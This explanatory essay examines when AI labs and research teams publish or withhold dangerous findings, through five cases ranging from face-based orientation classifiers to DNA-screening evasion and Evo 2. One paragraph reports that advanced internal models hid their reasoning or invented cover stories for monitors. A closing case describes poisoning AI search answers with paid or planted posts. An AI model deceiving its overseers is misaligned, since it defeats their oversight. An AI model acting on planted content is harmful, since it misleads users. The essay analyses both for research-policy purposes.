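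The availability argument played no part in this decision, because competitors didn't have the scores, which could be useful to them. Mowshowitz points out that the scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then improved sharply. A rival that had concluded better prediction was no longer worth the money would learn that it still was, though not how to achieve it.

The benefit depends on whether others respond, and Microsoft's AI division did. It measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and reported 0.819, close to the result for the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開*. Pachocki had hoped for this exchange. Microsoft also learned how close it was to a leading competitor, which he had admitted might happen.

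One reply is far from an agreement, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki did not propose an initial limit or a date. Laboratories train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure also doesn't capture gains from later training. Pachocki acknowledged that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a laboratory could stay within a perplexity limit and still build a much more dangerous model.

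OpenAI has been much stricter about the design of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in 2026 because it suspected them of leaking information about those designs to an outside safety researcher. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and say they had been pressing for more cooperation on safety between companies. Anthropic also withheld design information when it gave staff of the evaluation group METR access much like an employee's. It told its employees to share information with them, but excluded model architectures because of the risk of leaks.

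### Models that staff don't want to release

Two days after Pachocki's post, Mills explained why staff at OpenAI and Anthropic feared releasing their strongest internal models. More than two dozen sources told her that the models had become hard to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for the people monitoring them. Some staff thought the problem could be fixed. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models, and several feared that executives would put profit first.

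These worries are mostly about what the models might do by themselves. The availability argument doesn't address them, because the existence of a rival's equally capable model doesn't show that a company can control its own. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and July's attack on the software platform Hugging Face strongly supports this, since the models involved were unreleased. Anthropic said its responsibility began with training and covered its own use of a model, and that it had delayed the training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

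Some people at the companies favor keeping the most capable models internal and offering the public only what the models produce, such as products for science and business. OpenAI already handles its work in mathematics this way. This makes misuse harder because outsiders can't send the model their own requests. But unless the company chooses to tell them, outsiders have to judge a discovery without knowing how the model was prompted or how often it failed.

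## How research teams have decided about their own papers

Researchers outside the large AI companies usually face this decision over a single paper, and many explain their choice in print. A common defence is that other people could already do the same work. Five cases from 2017 to 2026 show that other people can have a team's tools without knowing what the team found.

### Guessing sexual orientation from photographs

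Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang of Stanford University trained an algorithm to guess people's sexual orientation, using 35,326 photographs of faces from an American dating website. They announced the result in 2017, and a leading psychology journal published the paper in 2018.

| Who judged | Men (% correct) | Women (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, one photograph per person | 81 | 71 |
| Algorithm, five photographs per person | 91 | 83 |
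| Human judges | 61 | 54 |

These figures come from a test in which the algorithm compares one gay and one straight person of the same sex and picks which is gay, so a coin toss would score 50%. Finding gay people in a crowd is harder because most of the crowd is straight. Kosinski and Wang, in *Author Note*, give the example of 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay. Of the 100 men the algorithm rated most likely to be gay, 47 were, and of the top 10, nine were. Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, calculated that if 4% of people are gay and a classifier is right about 90% of each group, only 27% of the people it flags as gay are gay. A government using such a classifier would therefore often be wrong if it flagged many people, but could often be right if it flagged only a few. It could do great harm in either case, including to straight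 people it misidentified.

Critics also disputed what the algorithm had detected. Kosinski and Wang thought that gay and straight people's faces differed in shape as well as in grooming, and suggested that hormones before birth were a cause. In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell argued that the differences were in grooming, style and camera angle. They surveyed 8,000 Americans and found that straight women wore eyeshadow much more often than lesbians, and that gay men wore glasses more often than straight men. Guessing from eyeshadow alone identified which of two women was the lesbian 63% of the time. Seven yes-or-no questions, mostly about appearance, raised this to 70%, close to the algorithm's 71% from one photograph. They also suspected that straight men tend to take selfies from slightly below, which makes the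 chin look larger and the forehead smaller.

Kosinski and Wang answered that the outline of the face alone was enough to classify men with over 70% accuracy and women with over 60%, and that the algorithm did about as well on pictures from Facebook. Neither point rules out the critics' explanation, because camera angle changes the apparent outline of a face, and people choose their own Facebook pictures too. The men in the Facebook sample had also liked at least two pages with names such as "I love being gay", as Gelman and colleagues point out, so they were fairly open about their sexuality.

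The study didn't test the algorithm on people who conceal their orientation, who are the most at risk. It might work less well on them if it mainly relies on signals that openly gay people send on purpose. Kosinski and Wang reasonably replied that many grooming choices are unconscious, so people could reveal their orientation without knowing it.

### Whether the defence holds

Kosinski and Wang said they had found the results disturbing and spent a long time considering whether to publish. They decided that publishing would give no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade people's privacy, because they had used off-the-shelf software, public data and standard methods. They also said that companies and governments already used tools meant to reveal intimate traits from faces, and that the public deserved to know.

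They were largely right about the tools. Two other teams later reproduced the result with their own data, which shows that the work was fairly easy to repeat. But both did so after the paper came out, so their success doesn't show that anyone would have done the work without it. The evidence that governments and companies already had this ability is weaker. It consists mainly of patents and press reports, and a patent doesn't show that an invention works.

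The paper added a measurement of accuracy and a great deal of publicity, including a cover feature in *The Economist*. The publicity was an attention hazard because it could give the idea to a persecutor who had never thought of using face recognition this way. The software's availability made the hazard worse, since the persecutor could act on the idea at once. Wang and Kosinski also posted anonymised data and analysis code. John Leuner, who carried out one of the replications, was more cautious and didn't disclose where he got his photographs, according to Hagendorff.

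A warning is more useful when people can act on it. In 2013 Kosinski showed that Facebook "likes" reveal intimate traits, and within weeks Facebook stopped making them public by default. Nobody can make faces private in the same way. Kosinski and Wang concede that even the best laws and technology are unlikely to guarantee privacy and that few people would cover their faces, so they put their hope in more tolerant societies. These concessions undercut their argument that publication would let people take preventive measures.

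Their defence answers the charge that they gave persecutors a tool, but not the charge that they gave them the idea and a reason to believe it would work. If the critics are right about what the algorithm detects, that belief is partly mistaken, but the police could still arrest people because of it.

### Toxic molecules from a drug-discovery model

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, uses machine learning to look for new drugs and to predict whether molecules would be toxic. When a Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak about how people might misuse such technology, its researchers realised they had never considered the question. They tested whether their model could propose poisons. In less than six hours it produced about 40,000 molecules that it rated as highly toxic. Some were known nerve agents, and others were new molecules that it predicted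 would be even deadlier.

Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues described the experiment in *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (2022). They published the general finding but withheld the details, including the structures of the new molecules. They had not made any of the molecules, so nobody knows how accurate the predictions were.

The researchers chose to publish a warning because comparable software and data were already public and other drug companies were probably as unprepared as they had been. Fabio Urbina told The Verge that they wanted to get ahead of the problem, since an adversary might already be thinking about it. He applied this availability argument only to the idea. It couldn't have justified publishing the molecules, because the full list existed only on the company's own computers.

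Leaving out the molecules took little away from the warning. A chemist or an official can grasp the danger without seeing a single structure.

But the redaction protected less than it might seem to, because somebody with the skill to use such a model could probably fill in the missing details once they had the idea. The researchers admitted as much when they wrote that they could erase the molecules but not "the knowledge of how to recreate them". The difficulty of turning a molecule on the list into a weapon protects the public more. An attacker would still have to make the chemical, survive handling it and find a way to spread it. Existing nerve agents are extremely deadly, so a longer list of candidates wouldn't help most attackers.

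Urbina and colleagues also proposed precautions for the rest of the field, including structured access to models, ethics training for students and a hotline for reporting suspected misuse. Their paper was useful mainly to people who build such models, who could act on it straight away.

### Gaps in DNA screening

Companies that make DNA to order use software to check whether a customer has asked for something dangerous, such as the gene for a toxin. Much of this software compares the order with known dangerous sequences. In 2023 researchers at Microsoft began to investigate whether AI tools for designing proteins could defeat the check by producing a protein with an unfamiliar sequence that might still act like a known dangerous one.

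In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools* (2025), Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used AI to design more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 worrying proteins and ran them through four screening programs, which missed many of them. The team didn't make any of the proteins, so it is uncertain how many would have worked.

The researchers treated the problem like a software flaw, telling the makers of the screening software and the US government before they told the public. They also worked with the software makers on improvements. The improved programs caught on average about 97% of the altered proteins that seemed most likely to work. A preprint described the project in December 2024, and *Science* published the paper in October 2025, about two years after the work began.

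The comparison with computer security fits this case much better than it fitted GPT-2, where, as EFF objected, there was no vendor to warn. Here there were only a few vendors, who knew they were responsible and could send an update to the companies that used their software. But Adam Clore, who worked on the project at the DNA manufacturer Integrated DNA Technologies, told MIT Technology Review that the patch was incomplete and that the technology kept changing. The patch also does nothing about orders that nobody screens.

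The team kept the sequences and some of the code out of the paper. Researchers who want them apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, which checks who they are and why they need the material. IBBIS applies stricter conditions to the more dangerous material. Microsoft gave IBBIS money to keep the arrangement going. *Science* accepted the arrangement in place of the usual public data. During the dispute over the H5N1 papers, officials had failed to find a practical way to restrict access in this way.

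Many protein-design tools were already free to download, so a skilled attacker could have had the same idea. But the attacker would not have known whether the altered sequences got past the screening, and couldn't easily have found out without placing suspicious orders. The paper reports that many sequences once got through and that a few still might, but it doesn't identify them. By the time it was published, knowing that many had once got through was of little help to an attacker.

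### Viruses left out of Evo 2

A team can also try to leave a dangerous ability out of a model it publishes. In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation in California, released Evo 2, which learns from DNA much as a language model learns from text. It can predict whether a mutation is harmful and write new stretches of DNA. The institute published the weights, the code and the training data. But Brixi and colleagues had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi.

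Brixi and colleagues excluded the genomes, which are in public databases, not to keep them secret but to release a model that hadn't learned to interpret or write them. No database gives a person that skill. The exclusion worked by the team's own tests, at least for the model as released. Evo 2 was little better than chance at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins from human viruses.

A model's skill at designing viruses might matter, because in September 2025 King and colleagues reported using Evo models to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, 16 of which worked in the laboratory. Such viruses don't infect people and could be useful against antibiotic-resistant bacteria. Nobody has shown that a model could do this for a human virus, which is a much harder task.

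Anyone can train the published weights further, so the exclusion lasts only if extra training can't restore what is missing. Black and colleagues tested this in *Open-Weight Genome Language Model Safeguards* (2025) by training Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. After this training, the model was better at predicting the sequences of viruses it hadn't seen. It could also tell which coronavirus mutations help the virus escape immunity, but only slightly better than chance (it scored 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The researchers concluded that extra training can restore some of the missing ability.

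*GeneBreaker* (2025) reports that Evo 2, without retraining, could produce sequences closely resembling known human viruses in up to 60% of attempts. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because an attacker can already download the genomes of known viruses. The result would be alarming only if the model wrote a new sequence that worked.

The evidence so far shows that the exclusion can be partly undone, though the capabilities people have recovered are weak. Publishing the weights made this easier, because people can download them instead of training a model from scratch. Training the largest version of Evo 2 took several months on more than 2,000 specialised processors, which few groups could afford. The exclusion also harms honest users, because scientists who study human viruses get a worse tool. Some of them will have good reasons to retrain it, and if they publish their versions,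 anyone else can use those without doing the retraining themselves.

### Buying a place in AI search

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) is a study from Fudan University in Shanghai of how easily someone can get false claims into the answers of AI search services. The researchers collected 17,211 citations from 10 services and found that each service repeatedly cited a limited set of websites. They tested 22 publishing platforms linked to frequently cited sites, and 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. When the researchers posted articles about a made-up engineering technique, eight of the 10 services cited the articles within a week.

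They then checked whether anyone was selling this kind of manipulation and found 13 companies that offered to raise a client's visibility in AI answers. They also paid a seller of such services $14 to promote a fictitious imaging method. Within 28 minutes the seller had put 13 posts on five websites. An hour later Doubao, a Chinese AI assistant, cited one of the posts and repeated the made-up details.

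The researchers said they published because the threat was already on the market, the measurements would help defenders more than manipulators, and nobody could judge how serious the problem was without the measurements.

The purchase is unusually direct evidence for the first reason, though it involved only one seller and one search service, and the researchers didn't verify what the 13 companies claimed to achieve. Their second reason is plausible but untested, as are the defences they suggest. Some of the measurements could help a manipulator save money. For instance, 20 posts on one website were associated with only about five times as many citations as a single post, although the topics also differed. The third reason supports publishing to the extent that private warnings weren't enough. The researchers had already reported their findings to all 10 services, and six had acknowledged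 them, but regulators and other researchers would have learned nothing from those reports.

They still withheld their templates and other tools. Anyone with $14 can buy a batch of posts, but the purchase doesn't include the tools used to produce them, so the availability argument alone doesn't justify publishing those tools. Free tools would let people manipulate answers on a large scale without paying for each order or going through a seller who could refuse or keep records.

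The more important difference is that a search company can use the measurements to decide which websites to trust less, but doesn't need the templates to do that. Publishing the tools would have added a small risk for almost no public benefit.

### What was available, and to whom

| Case | What was already available | To whom | What publication added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual orientation | Face-recognition software and photographs | Anyone with some training in machine learning | Measured accuracy and wide publicity |
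| Toxic molecules | Similar software and toxicity data | People with skills in chemistry and machine learning | The idea, and proof that it took little effort |
| DNA screening | Protein-design tools | People with skills in protein design | News of a gap that was by then mostly closed |
| Evo 2 | The excluded genomes | Anyone | A powerful model that others can retrain |
| AI search | A manipulation service | Anyone with $14 | Measurements of what works and how often |

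In every case the ingredients were public, but only the last team had much evidence that anyone was already combining them to do harm. The Fudan researchers got that evidence by buying the service. Kosinski and Wang could similarly have tested whether a product on sale could infer people's sexual orientation. A positive result would have supported their defence much better than a patent, and might have interested regulators more than another algorithm.

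The teams also differed in whether their warnings could help protect people. Microsoft's researchers had mostly fixed the problem before they published. Urbina and colleagues warned companies that could restrict their own models, and the Fudan researchers warned services that could change which websites they cite. Kosinski and Wang warned people who can't change their faces. Of all the teams, Kosinski and Wang most needed strong evidence that persecutors already had the ability, but their evidence was among the weakest.

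Urbina and colleagues, Microsoft's researchers and the Fudan team all published their findings and withheld the material that someone could use directly. They had to claim only that the withheld part was harder to get than the published part, not that the knowledge was secret. The Arc Institute did roughly the reverse. It published the material that people could use and tried to remove the danger from it. If someone restores the missing ability and publishes the result, the institute can't withdraw it. IBBIS, by contrast, can still refuse the next applicant.
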